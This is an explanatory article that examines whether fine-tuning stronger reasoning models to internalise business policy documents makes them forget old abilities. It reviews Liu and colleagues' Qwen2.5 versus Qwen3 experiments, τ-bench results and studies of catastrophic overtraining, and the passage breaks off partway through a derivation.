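# Do stronger reasoning models forget more when fine-tuned on narrow new rules? The evidence and the safeguards

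## Writing rules into a model's weights

Companies use AI agents, which are language models that can call software tools, for jobs such as changing a flight or refunding an order. They usually supply the rules an agent must follow by putting the whole policy document for the job into every prompt. A company can instead train the model to follow the document when it isn't in the prompt, which is called internalisation. This training alters a model that already works, so the model may lose abilities it had or apply old and new rules in the wrong places.

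### An airline agent and its baggage rules

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a small simulated airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, a policy document and a language model that plays the customer. The document sets how many bags each passenger may check for free, and each extra bag costs $50.

| Membership | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
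| Regular | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gold | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Because the booking software does not apply these rules, the agent has to look up the customer's membership and cabin, find the allowance, count the bags and enter the number to charge for. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got this wrong with the rules in its prompt. A silver member with an economy ticket and one checked bag asked to add a second. The second bag should have been free, but the agent charged $50 for it.

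Liu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois and Amazon, want to take such documents out of the prompt. Their study first appeared as a preprint in October 2025. The τ-bench documents are around 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Liu and colleagues estimate that commercial policy prompts can reach about 50,000 tokens, though companies do not publish the real figures. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from largely the same group, compares this with user queries of 50 to 200 tokens. On those figures, the policy takes up 20 to 250 times as much input as the query, and it is included again with each new query.

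A company can cut this cost without training by shortening the prompt or storing the model's intermediate calculations for reuse, although the material must still accompany every query, according to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026). It can also retrieve only the passages relevant to each query. Liu and colleagues tried one retrieval system, GraphRAG, on two policy documents with 50 queries each, and it led to no correct answers. Retrieval may miss relevant rules because, for instance, a query about booking a ticket may have no obvious link to a rule about bag allowances for frequent customers. Liu and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, and it covers only one system, so retrieval may still work well enough for some companies.

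A model trained on a set of rules may also need retraining when the rules change. *SIRF* (2026) describes an industrial content-control model that draws on roughly a hundred policy specifications. The model's developers trained in only the slow-changing rules, because full retraining after each change would cost too much. They handled the rest with adjustable thresholds and light further training.

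### The objective

Liu and colleagues define internalisation by comparing two inputs to the same model. Let q be the customer's query, I the general instruction to the agent, P the full policy document and M_θ the model with weights θ. Full internalisation aims at

M_θ(q, I, P) ∼ M_θ(q, I)

where the sign ∼ stands for equivalent outputs. A company may have several policies, or several versions of one, so Liu and colleagues give each a policy identifier, a short unique tag such as Policy-1356X, and put the tag where the document used to be. With pid for the identifier, the objective becomes

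M_θ(q, I, P) ∼ M_θ(q, I, pid)

Given the query, the instruction and the tag, the model should answer as it did when it had the whole document instead of the tag. For the silver member, the agent should still look up the membership and cabin and apply the two-bag allowance, without the baggage rules in its prompt. A separate routing system would choose the tag for each query. Experiments are needed to measure how well a tag confines a rule to the queries where it applies.

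Context distillation applies this idea to any text, not only rules. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes success as the model "behaving as if c were provided in context", where c is the text. Taken literally, this target can be met by reproducing the model's errors. If a model wrongly charges the silver member $50 with the document in its prompt, it would meet the target by charging $50 without it. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by training on worked examples whose actions are correct by construction.

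Training also has to match the conditions of use. When Wang and colleagues left the policy in the prompt during training and removed it afterwards, the results were close to random. Conversely, *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that once a model has internalised a text, putting the text back into the prompt can lower its performance.

### How training changes a model

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token at each position in a text. Its weights, which are numbers representing the strengths of the connections in its network, determine this calculation. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. A model's prior is the knowledge and habits it has before any new training begins.

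Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes afterwards and uses far less data. The trainers supply answers and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

L_SFT = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is everything before it, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to that token. If the right entry for paid bags is 0 and the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, the token adds −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. Liu and colleagues count only the agent's reasoning and actions in this sum, leaving out the customer's words and the booking software's replies.

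Continued pretraining uses the same training objective as the original pretraining and applies it to every token of the new text. This text can include paraphrases of the rules, questions about them and simulated cases.

After each batch of examples, the training program moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. With a higher rate, the model usually learns new material faster, but its weights also tend to move further from their pretrained values.

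Trainers can restrict which weights change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The adapter consists of pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is added to one of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), a pair with an inner width, or rank, of 32 has 262,144 weights, less than 2% of the matrix's total. Old behaviour can still change, because the model runs on the sum of the frozen weights and the adapter.

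Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. For the baggage request, the model might write that the customer is a silver member in economy, that two bags are free, and that there is nothing to pay. A reasoning model is one trained to work this way, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a reward for good ones. OpenAI states in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that reasoning helps its models follow the guidelines and policies it has set. Chains of thought can also serve as training data. They are called gold if the experimenters supply them and self-generated if they come from the model about to be trained.

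On-policy data is text that trainers sample from the model in its current state during training. Off-policy data comes from anywhere else, such as human experts, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. "Policy" here means the model's behaviour, not a rule document. If trainers collect the model's own reasoning once, before training, that data starts out close to on-policy and becomes more off-policy as the weights change.

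Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that the source of the training answers matters for internalisation because a model in use has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and a model trained only on answers written by others has not practised this. In their method, a student model answers without the document. A teacher model with the document then assigns its own probabilities at each token of the student's answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

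### KL divergence

That comparison requires a measure of how far two sets of probabilities lie apart. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with probabilities a and b it is

D_KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_x a(x) ln [a(x) / b(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Consider a decision with two outcomes, no fee or a $50 fee. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the original model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the trained model from the original is

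0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

Two models that agree exactly have a divergence of zero. The order matters, since swapping the two models in this example gives 0.511. For a whole answer, Ye and colleagues average the divergence over all token positions.

The meaning of a small KL divergence depends on the two models compared. A small divergence between a student and a teacher that has the document means the student has learned to behave as the document requires. A small divergence between a trained model and its original version means the model's behaviour has changed little. This is good on unrelated tasks, but on the baggage question it may mean the training has failed.

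### Deliberative alignment

AI companies already train safety rules into models in much the same way. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure the company used for its o-series reasoning models. The developers first train a model to be helpful, without safety data. They then add the relevant safety text to the prompt and have the model write answers whose chains of thought refer to that text. Next they delete the safety text from the examples, filter the examples for quality and fine-tune the model on those that remain. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with a reward model that still has access to the safety rules.

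This is internalisation with self-generated chain of thought, applied to a different kind of document. Liu and colleagues call it the work closest to their own, but argue that it covers general safety behaviour and not the nested conditions found in business rules. Alignment midtraining, a newer related method, comes earlier in a model's development. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trains base models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents about a fact, rule or motivation before any instruction fine-tuning.

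### Four outcomes that look alike

An airline agent can go wrong after training in four ways. In the earlier example, a silver member in economy adds a second bag, which the new rule makes free. We assume the model's prior contains the common pattern that a second bag costs money.

| Outcome | What the agent does | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the new rule | It charges $50, and gives the wrong allowance when someone asks for it | Ask for the rule directly |
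| The model lost an old ability | It leaves the bag free, but miscalculates the price of a flight change, which it used to get right | Run the old and new versions on tasks that the new rule does not touch |
| An old habit overrides the new rule | It states the allowance correctly, then charges $50 anyway | Compare stating the rule with applying it |
| The new rule applies where it does not belong | It gives a free second bag to a customer of another airline that charges for one | Use a different policy, or leave out the identifier |

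Forgetting is the loss of an old ability, and a regression is a task that the original model handled but the fine-tuned model fails. Interference occurs when an old habit blocks a new rule or a new rule appears in the wrong place. The second case is also leakage if training tied the rule to one context.

A success rate alone often cannot distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one policy and then gave it a different policy in the prompt. Before training, the model completed 53% of tasks with a policy in its prompt. After SFT on gold chain of thought, it completed at most 2% with the replacement policy. The trained policy may have overridden the replacement, or the model may have lost its ability to work from a policy in the prompt. On a test of general instruction following, the trained model stayed within about three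 points of its original 44%, so the damage was fairly specific.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) gives better evidence that old behavior can persist after training. Pathmanathan and Huang used deliberative alignment to train six student models, of up to 14 billion weights, on safety reasoning from other models. The students still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests. In a good share of these failures, however, most of the answers were safe when they sampled eight per request, so the students had learned the safe response but did not give it reliably.

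The unsafe answers also had a lower KL divergence from the student's original version, meaning they resembled the old model more closely. The safe and unsafe groups overlapped, and KL divergence worked only moderately well for choosing between answers. Comparing the two models' internal activations worked better. Picking the one of eight answers that least resembled the original model on this measure cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three test sets, but it also lowered scores on two general tests by about 8% and 11%. The gain in safety supports the view that the unsafe answers came from the prior.

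### Catastrophic interference and the role of the starting model

Neural networks have long had a problem with losing old learning. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 simple sums that all involved adding one. Once it had learned them thoroughly, they trained it on further sums. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes the network's forgetting as "anything but gradual", whereas people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list fairly gradually.

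Today's models bring far more prior training to a new task than that network did, but it is unclear whether this protects them. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes an early remedy that relied on prior training, in which Hetherington first trained a network on many items of the same type as the new ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that, for policy documents, stronger reasoning models can be more vulnerable. A stronger model has more abilities to lose and perhaps firmer habits to overcome. But it may also need only a small change to its weights to learn a baggage rule, which would leave its other abilities largely intact. Is a stronger model more likely to lose old abilities, follow old habits instead of new rules, or apply new rules where they do not belong?

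## The two-model experiment behind the hypothesis

Liu and colleagues base their suspicion about stronger models on a comparison of two Alibaba models with about 32 billion weights each, Qwen3-32B and the older Qwen2.5-32B. With a policy document in the prompt, Qwen3 completed far more tasks than Qwen2.5. After both received the same kind of training, Qwen2.5 did better than Qwen3 without the document. Most of the experiment measures how well the two models learned new rules. A few further tests show what Qwen3 could no longer do, but Qwen2.5 has no such tests.

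### Artificial policies with adjustable difficulty

Real policy documents differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a model fails on one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote CC-Gen, a program that generates artificial policies whose difficulty the experimenter can set. For each policy, it also generates databases, customer queries and the correct sequence of actions for each query. The policies have no real-world subject. The agent looks up profiles with numbered attributes, calculates values from them and enters the results with a software tool.

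CC-Gen has two main settings, task level and workflow level. At task level 5, a policy defines five types of task, each needing five values. The workflow level is the depth of the if–else conditions that determine a value. The airline's baggage rule has a depth of two, because the allowance depends on the membership and then on the cabin. In early tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, deeper conditions hurt performance most and extra tasks hurt it somewhat less. The number of databases made little difference, with success rates of 91%, 87% and 88% for three, five and ten databases.

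One sample policy at task level 5 and workflow level 1 has the following rules for its first type of task. The agent fetches one profile from each of three databases, here called A, B and C. The attribute values in the last column are made up.

| Value | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 26 and 96 to attribute 8 of profile C, divide by 3 and round down | 40 gives 54 |
| 2 | Copy attribute 3 of profile A | "sales" |
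| 3 | Count the numbers above 50 among attribute 7 of B, attribute 2 of C, 90 and 96 | 72 and 18 give 3 |
| 4 | Use attribute 1 of C if it is more than 4, otherwise use 4 | 7 gives 7 |
| 5 | Take the largest of attribute 7 of B, attribute 2 of C, 51 and 59 | 72 and 18 give 72 |

An agent with the document in its prompt can read off numbers such as 26 and 96. After internalisation it has to recall them, and nothing from pretraining would contradict them or help it guess them. This experiment can therefore hardly produce a clash between an old habit and a new rule, such as charging for a second bag that is now free. If the trained rules interfere with anything, it is more likely another policy.

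A task counts as complete only if every action in the sequence is correct, so small differences in accuracy can become large differences in success. Suppose a model gets each of five values right with the same probability, independently of the others. At a probability of 0.86 it completes 0.86⁵, or about 47%, of tasks, and at 0.97 it completes about 86%. Liu and colleagues scored individual entries only in the early tests. In one of these, with twelve tasks and workflow level 2, Qwen3-8B completed 2% of tasks, although about 30% of the entries in its tool calls were correct.

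### Training in two stages

The training data consists mainly of gold trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one task, with the query, the general instruction, the policy identifier, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. CC-Gen supplied the correct tool calls, and Liu and colleagues constructed the reasoning by hand. They trained separate copies of each model on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 trajectories.

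SFT on these trajectories alone needed a lot of data and worked poorly on deeply nested rules. Random queries rarely cover every branch of a complicated condition, so a model may see few examples of some branches. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stage before SFT, called category-aware policy continued pretraining (CAP-CPT).

1. The model analyses the policy before its own training begins. It lists the tasks, splits the document into separate rules and notes which tasks each rule affects.
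2. It sorts the rules into four categories. A factual rule might give the time a refund takes, and a behavioural rule might require the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. A simple conditional rule might allow cancellation only for a trip that has not been flown. The baggage allowance is a complex conditional rule.
3. A language model writes paraphrases of the rules along with questions and answers about them, including questions on every branch of the conditional rules. This gives fewer than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs.
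4. For each behavioural rule, the program adds 1,000 examples of an agent that obeys it.
5. For each conditional rule, it adds 5,000 simulated cases. Each case takes values from the databases and works out the answer that the rule requires.
6. The model trains on all of this text and on the gold trajectories, learning to predict every token. SFT on the gold trajectories follows.

The simulated cases make up most of this data. A policy with five tasks and five values per task can have 25 conditional rules, which yields up to 125,000 cases.

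The training sizes that Liu and colleagues report count only the gold trajectories. A CAP-CPT run with 1,000 trajectories may also include more than 100,000 simulated cases, and it uses each trajectory in both stages. Comparisons with SFT alone therefore partly compare different amounts of data. In one check on Qwen3, Liu and colleagues put all the CAP-CPT data into the SFT stage. At workflow level 3, with 30,000 trajectories, this version completed 42% of tasks, SFT on the trajectories alone completed 36%, and the full method completed 47%. Without the simulated cases, the full method completed 44%, so these cases, which made up most of the added data, contributed only three percentage points at this training size.

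### Qwen2.5 overtakes Qwen3

The main results come from policies with five tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Each trained version used 30,000 gold trajectories, and only the untrained models had the document in the prompt.

| Model | Workflow level | Untrained, policy in prompt | SFT alone | CAP-CPT, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 7 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2 | 4 | 59 | 90 |
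| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 1 | 52 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 82 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 62 | 42 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 53 | 36 | 47 |

Qwen2.5 could barely use the document when it was in the prompt, but after CAP-CPT and SFT it completed nearly every task at workflow level 1 and most at level 3. Qwen3 finished slightly below its original score at all three levels. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of tasks at workflow level 1. Qwen2.5 rose from 26% to 99% with three tasks, from 2% to 96% with eight, and from 1% to 91% with twelve. Qwen3 went from 83% to 86% with three tasks, from 75% to 76% with eight, and from 71% to 70% with twelve.

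Qwen3 did fairly well by the definition of internalisation, staying within six points of its original score in all six settings with prompts up to 97.3% shorter. Qwen2.5 far exceeded its original score because it trained on correct answers instead of its own. Qwen3 trained on the same kind of answers, so its failure to improve in the same way needs an explanation.

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation they call intuitive. They suggest that Qwen3's ability rests largely on what it learned in pretraining, which leaves limited room for improvement. Its richer knowledge would also make it more fragile. Further training might make it forget broader abilities or overfit to the artificial trajectories, learning their peculiarities instead of the general rules. Qwen2.5's knowledge would be less entrenched, so training could fill gaps without overwriting much. In support, they note that Qwen3 did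 better when trained on reasoning it had written itself.

In their list of limitations, under "Fragility of strong priors", they extend this explanation into a more general warning that "stronger reasoning models can be more prone to policy-specific interference and forgetting". They add that they cannot guarantee that general instruction following won't get worse.

### A low score on new rules is not forgetting

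The scores after training measure how well each model learned the new policy. Neither model could have known the rules beforehand, and with SFT on 1,000 trajectories both still completed at most 4% of tasks in these settings. At workflow level 3, Qwen3 then rose to 36% with SFT alone and to 47% with CAP-CPT. The original 53% came from a different test, in which the model could read the document. The drop from 53% to 47% therefore shows that Qwen3 worked slightly less well from memory than with the document in front of it, not that it lost an ability.

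Forgetting could still have lowered the score indirectly. For example, if training damaged Qwen3's arithmetic or tool use, the model would make more mistakes when applying rules it had learned. The task scores alone are not enough to distinguish this from poor learning.

Limited room for improvement cannot explain the result either. At workflow level 3, Qwen3 started at 53%, which left 47 points to gain, but it finished at 47%. Qwen2.5 reached 85% with the same rules and the same number of trajectories.

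Overfitting is possible but has little direct support. The test queries come from the same generator as the training queries, so a model that had only adapted to artificial tasks should still do well on them. Memorising individual trajectories would lower the score, and more varied data should then help. Qwen3's score at workflow level 3 rose with more trajectories, from 16% at 1,000 to 27%, 39%, 41% and then 47%, but a model that learns these rules more slowly would be expected to improve in the same way. Qwen2.5 had levelled off at 85% by 20,000 trajectories, while Qwen3 was still improving at 30,000.

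Qwen3's disadvantage also varied with the training method and the difficulty of the rules. With SFT alone at workflow level 3, the two models performed almost equally at three of the five training sizes.

| Gold trajectories | Qwen2.5, SFT alone | Qwen3, SFT alone | Qwen2.5, CAP-CPT and SFT | Qwen3, CAP-CPT and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 36 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 13 | 63 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 17 | 72 | 39 |
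| 20,000 | 32 | 31 | 85 | 41 |
| 30,000 | 52 | 36 | 85 | 47 |

With SFT alone at workflow level 1, Qwen2.5 completed 80% of tasks after training on 5,000 trajectories, while Qwen3 completed only 41%. On the hardest rules, the gap almost vanished at some training sizes, which counts against the idea that firmly held knowledge generally makes a model harder to train. These results may be misleading because there was only one run at each size.

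### What Qwen3 could no longer do

Four further tests of Qwen3 at task level 5 and workflow level 3 provide better evidence of forgetting. In the substitution test, the prompt contains a complete policy that the model was not trained on. In the override test, it contains the trained policy's identifier and the text of some changed rules. The referral test asks questions about the trained policy, such as how to calculate a value, and another language model grades the answers. The last test is IFEval, a public benchmark of general instruction following. All scores are out of 100, and the ranges cover the five training sizes.

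| Test | Untrained | SFT alone | CAP-CPT, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 53 | 0 to 2 | 5 to 8 |
| Override | 53 | 0 | 9, rising to 25 |
| Referral | 76 | 0 | 59, falling to 13 |
| IFEval | 44 | 42 to 47 | 43 to 47 |

The loss is clearest on substitution, where the task type and prompt format stayed the same, and CAP-CPT reduced it only slightly. The 53% baseline matches the figure for the original policy, so it may not come from the replacement policies. Scores can also vary a good deal at the same difficulty level. At task level 5 and workflow level 1, Qwen3-8B completed 59% of tasks in one set of tests and 85% in another, but a fall of at least 45 points is much larger than that difference.

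The loss also came early. After SFT on 1,000 trajectories, Qwen3 completed 1% of tasks under the policy it had trained on and 1% under a different policy in its prompt. It had hardly learned the trained policy, so that policy is unlikely to have overridden the one in the prompt. It seems more likely that Qwen3 had stopped using a document in the prompt, since its training examples contained no such document. Still, the partly learned rules might have interfered.

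Two simple checks could help explain these failures. Experimenters could put the trained policy back into the prompt. The prompt and the training would then agree, so a model that still failed would have lost the ability to use a document. They could also look at the wrong answers. Suppose a replacement policy changes 26 and 96 in the sample rule to 10 and 70, so that the correct result for an attribute value of 40 falls from 54 to 40. A model that entered 54 would be applying the old policy, while any other wrong number would suggest a different fault. Liu and colleagues report only success rates for this test.

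On override tasks, the model must recall the unchanged rules and take the changed ones from the prompt, so it can hardly do better than it does on the trained policy itself. With CAP-CPT, Qwen3's override scores were about half its ordinary scores at every training size (9 against 16 at the smallest and 25 against 47 at the largest). The share of successes lost did not clearly grow with more training. With SFT alone, Qwen3 completed no override tasks at any size, even when it completed 36% of ordinary tasks.

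In the referral test, Qwen3 answered questions about the policy best immediately after CAP-CPT. SFT then reduced its score, which was 59 after 1,000 trajectories and 13 after 30,000. Over the same range, its success at applying the rules rose from 16% to 47%. The drop in the question-answering score counts as forgetting, but Qwen3 lost knowledge from the previous training stage rather than from its prior.

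The loss also depended on the content of the last training stage. When Liu and colleagues put the CAP-CPT data, including the questions and answers, into the SFT stage, referral scores stayed between 61 and 68. With 30,000 trajectories, this version scored 48 points higher on referral than the full method and five points lower on ordinary tasks. Both versions used the same model, so the model's strength cannot explain the difference.

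IFEval scores barely changed. With 541 prompts, a score near 44 has a standard error of about two points, so changes this small could easily be due to chance. IFEval is the only general test in the study, and its results do not support the idea that Qwen3 forgot its broader abilities. The test does not cover mathematics, programming or the use of unfamiliar tools, so Qwen3 could have become worse in those areas.

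### No matching tests of Qwen2.5

Showing that stronger models are more prone to forgetting requires comparing how much both models forget. Liu and colleagues report substitution, override, referral and IFEval results only for Qwen3. Their appendix has more Qwen2.5 results, but these all measure task completion under the trained policy.

A substitution test of Qwen2.5 at this difficulty would reveal little in any case. The untrained model completed only 1% of tasks with a policy in the prompt, so it could lose at most one percentage point, while Qwen3 could lose 53. Even if the same training completely destroyed the ability in both models, Qwen3, the stronger model, would appear far more fragile.

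A fairer comparison would use abilities that both models have to a similar degree at the start. An easier policy would help, although even at the lowest difficulty in the study Qwen2.5 completed only 26% of tasks, compared with Qwen3's 83%. IFEval or a test of school mathematics might be more suitable. A referral test of Qwen2.5 would also show whether SFT erased its knowledge of the policy to the same extent as Qwen3's, since both models would have learned the policy from scratch.

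### A small difference on τ-bench

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent handles orders, returns and exchanges. They changed the benchmark so that the customer states the whole request at the start. Qwen3 attempted 500 training tasks with the policy in its prompt, and its 282 successful attempts became the SFT data. CAP-CPT was less thorough here than on the artificial policies. The automatic analysis found all the complex conditional rules but only 60% of the factual rules and 55% of the behavioural ones.

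The untrained Qwen3 completed 26.96% of the test tasks with the policy in its prompt. After SFT alone it completed 23.48%, and after CAP-CPT and SFT it completed 28.70% with an input about 35% shorter. Yao and colleagues report 115 retail tasks, and the three percentages match 31, 27 and 33 completed tasks exactly. The apparent loss from SFT is therefore four tasks, and the apparent gain from the full method is two.

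Such differences can easily arise by chance. For a single result of 31 out of 115, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 36%, which includes all three scores. A task-by-task comparison would be more precise, because the versions faced the same tasks. Even if the untrained and SFT versions differed only on the four lost tasks, chance would produce four changes in the same direction 12.5% of the time. On the same assumption, it would produce the two-task gain 50% of the time. The six-task gap between the two trained versions would occur by chance about 3% of the time if no other task changed. If the better version had instead gained ten tasks and lost four, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

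Results on this benchmark vary between attempts. In the original version, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but Yao and colleagues found that it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of them. Some of that variation came from the simulated customer, which Liu and colleagues removed. Their τ-bench figures show that Qwen3 performed about as well with the shorter input, but not whether SFT alone harmed it. They did not report repeated runs or test Qwen2.5 on this benchmark.

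### Other differences between the two models

Even a complete set of tests would leave the cause uncertain, because Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 differ in more than their ability to follow policies. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team, Qwen3 was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, and on 119 languages instead of 29. The models' internal designs are similar but not identical.

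Pretraining alone is unlikely to explain why Qwen3 was so much better with a policy in its prompt. The Qwen team compared the two 32-billion-weight models just after pretraining. Qwen2.5 scored 83.3 and Qwen3 83.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and they scored 92.9 and 93.4 on school mathematics problems. The largest gap on any of 15 tests was about ten points. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, however, Qwen2.5 completed 7% of tasks at workflow level 1 and Qwen3 completed 82%. Even Qwen3-8B, with a quarter of the weights, completed 59%. Most of the advantage therefore probably came from later training or from the way Qwen3 reasons before it acts. This weakens the suggestion that richer pretrained knowledge made Qwen3 fragile.

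The later training differed considerably. Qwen2.5's developers used more than a million SFT examples, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Two stages of reinforcement learning followed, as *Large Language Models* (2025) explains. One used pairs of better and worse answers, and the other scored eight answers to each query. Qwen3's developers began with long chains of thought on mathematics, programming and logic, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Next, they taught the model to also answer without reasoning, and they finished with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. Liu and colleagues call the older model only Qwen-2.5-32B, which could mean either the pretrained version or the one with instruction training. A purely pretrained model might do badly with a policy document because it has had little practice at following instructions.

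The format of the reasoning may matter too. By default, Qwen3 writes its reasoning in a marked block before it responds. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the model responds directly if an empty block is already supplied. Liu and colleagues do not state which mode they used or where they placed the gold reasoning. Step-by-step gold reasoning may have given Qwen2.5 a useful habit but replaced a better one that Qwen3 already had. The Qwen team guarded against this kind of damage when it used SFT to teach Qwen3 to answer without reasoning, by having the model itself generate the reasoning examples for that stage.

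Finally, each result comes from a single run, and Liu and colleagues report no comparison of learning rates. A learning rate that suits one model may be too high or too low for another, which could make it forget or learn slowly. Because the experiment compares only one stronger model with one weaker one, any of these differences could explain the result just as well as strength. Comparing versions of one model saved at different points in its pretraining would remove most of these differences, since the versions share a design and can go through the same later training.

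## Experiments that vary how long a model was pretrained

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during pretraining. Later checkpoints usually score better on general tests, so researchers can fine-tune several checkpoints of one model to study the effect of a stronger prior while keeping design and size fixed.

### How a better model can lose more

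Let L be a model's loss on its old text, θ its pretrained weights and Δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small change, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. Long pretraining has already moved the weights downhill, so the slope is close to zero and the middle term almost vanishes. If d is the length of the change and h is the curvature in its direction, what remains is

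rise in old loss ≈ ½ h d²

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula and calls h the sharpness. Sharpness depends on the direction of the change, so a model may be sharp for one fine-tuning task and flat for another.

Take two imaginary models. Model B is better than model A before fine-tuning, but ten times as sharp.

| | Model A | Model B |
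|---|---|---|
| Sharpness h | 1 | 10 |
| Old loss before fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Old loss after a step of 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.10 |
| Old loss after a step of 0.3 | 0.345 | 0.50 |

Model B forgets ten times as much as model A at either step length. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis is about forgetting, so by that measure B is always more fragile. But B ends up worse than A only if the step is longer than about 0.24, the length at which both models have an old loss of 0.328. B is therefore still the right choice for a company that only wants the best model after a small update.

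The formula does not imply that better models are sharper. Experiments have to show whether longer pretraining increases h.

### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six checkpoints from each of three open models. The checkpoints of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, had been pretrained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, those of OLMo-2-7B on 0.08 to 3.9 trillion, and those of Amber, which also has 7 billion weights, on 0.12 to 1.3 trillion.

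The researchers fine-tuned the models on two sets of instructions paired with answers: Anthropic-HH (180,000 examples) and a random 200,000 examples from TULU. In a third setting, LLaVA, they trained the models to follow instructions about images. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best score on the new task. They then tested general abilities such as reasoning, common sense and reading.

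Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the OLMo-1B checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, in which another model rates answers to instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining, and in OLMo-1B it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

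After image training, the later OLMo-1B checkpoints did no worse on the new task than earlier ones, but they lost more on several general tests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the loss was large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra pretraining.

A drop of 2% or 3% is small to call "catastrophic". By comparison, Qwen3 fell from 53% to at most 8% in the substitution test by Liu and colleagues. The larger OLMo model also showed no overtraining at up to 3 trillion tokens, although it might with more.

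Another weakness of this evidence is that each model's checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints had therefore seen more text and trained at a lower rate, and either difference could have made them fragile.

### Small models and random noise

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They measured old ability by perplexity on web text, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

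In their simplest test, they added random noise to the weights, scaled to each layer, instead of training the models on a new task. For noise of a given size, perplexity rose more in models with more pretraining. At first, the gains from further pretraining outweighed this added sensitivity, so the noisy versions improved too. Beyond a certain number of tokens, the sensitivity grew faster, and further pretraining made the noisy versions worse. With larger noise, this turning point came after fewer tokens, just as a longer step favours model A in the example above.

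Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. The distance the weights moved depended on the learning rate and hardly at all on the amount of pretraining, so the longer-pretrained models forgot more even though their weights had moved about as far as those of the other models.

In practice, trainers adjust the learning rate to the model. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that worked best on the new task, very long pretraining still eventually harmed the model's earlier abilities on four of the six datasets in their main results, which included mathematics and code. It harmed performance on the new task for two of the six. A lower rate could postpone the damage, but the model learned the new task less well.

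### A network with an exact solution

Springer and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough for mathematics to predict its behaviour. It has two layers and no nonlinear steps, and pretraining teaches it a series of features in order of size, largest first. Learning a feature of size σ lowers the old loss by σ². It also gives noise one more thing to damage. If the noise on each weight has variance γ² and the layers are d units wide (d is no longer a distance here), learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by

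2dγ²σ − σ²

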